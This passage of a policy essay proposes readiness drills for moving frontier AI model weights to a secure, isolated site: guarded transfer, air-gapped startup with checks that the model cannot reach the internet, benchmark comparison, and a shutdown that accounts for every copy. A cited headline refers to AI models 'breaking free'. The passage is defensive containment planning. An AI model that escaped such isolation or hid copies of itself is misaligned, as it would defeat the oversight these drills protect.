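Critics in and outside Congress want a clearer plan. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers had criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to take responsibility for the security of AI laboratories instead of leaving it to private businesses to decide.

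### What a readiness drill would test

A site that has never received a model in a hurry might not work the first time. A drill could use an older model that is already public, so a mistake would not release anything dangerous. It would have four parts:

1. **Moving the weights under guard.** The developer encrypts the model, and two people carry the drives to the site while the keys travel by another route. Staff check that the files match the originals. A fast drive can read 2 terabytes in well under an hour, so most of the delay will come from signatures, inspections and people who are hard to reach.
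2. **Starting the model on isolated hardware.** Engineers load it without downloading anything. This shows whether the site has the right chips and every piece of software the model needs. Others try to reach the internet from inside, to confirm that they can't.
3. **Running a fixed test set.** Evaluators give the model the same tasks it has already done on the developer's machines. If it solves about half of 500 tasks, chance alone would rarely make the two scores differ by more than six percentage points. A bigger gap suggests that the site is running the model badly and would understate its abilities.
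4. **Shutting down.** Staff stop every agent, cancel all passwords and keys, clear the chips' memory and account for every copy. The organizers could hide an extra copy beforehand to see whether anyone finds it.

The organizers should measure the time from the first call to the first completed test, and hold some drills at night without warning. The drills should include couriers, the chip supplier and the officials who have to approve the move, since any of these outsiders could delay the work, as the waste contractor did at Emory's Ebola unit.

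Nevo's quarterly attack exercises test whether spies could get in. A site also needs exercises that test how quickly it can start a model, because it could pass the attack exercises and still take three months to start one, or start one in a day and lose it to a bribed technician.

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a complete readiness drill, although an agency could have held one in secret. RAND's crisis exercise tested how officials would make decisions, not whether engineers could move a model. The installation at Los Alamos involved a real model and a sealed network, but it took months and there was no emergency. OpenAI locked away a dangerous model under pressure in July, but it did not have to run the model in isolation afterward. Los Alamos or another laboratory with suitable chips could hold a first drill now, without waiting for a new building.
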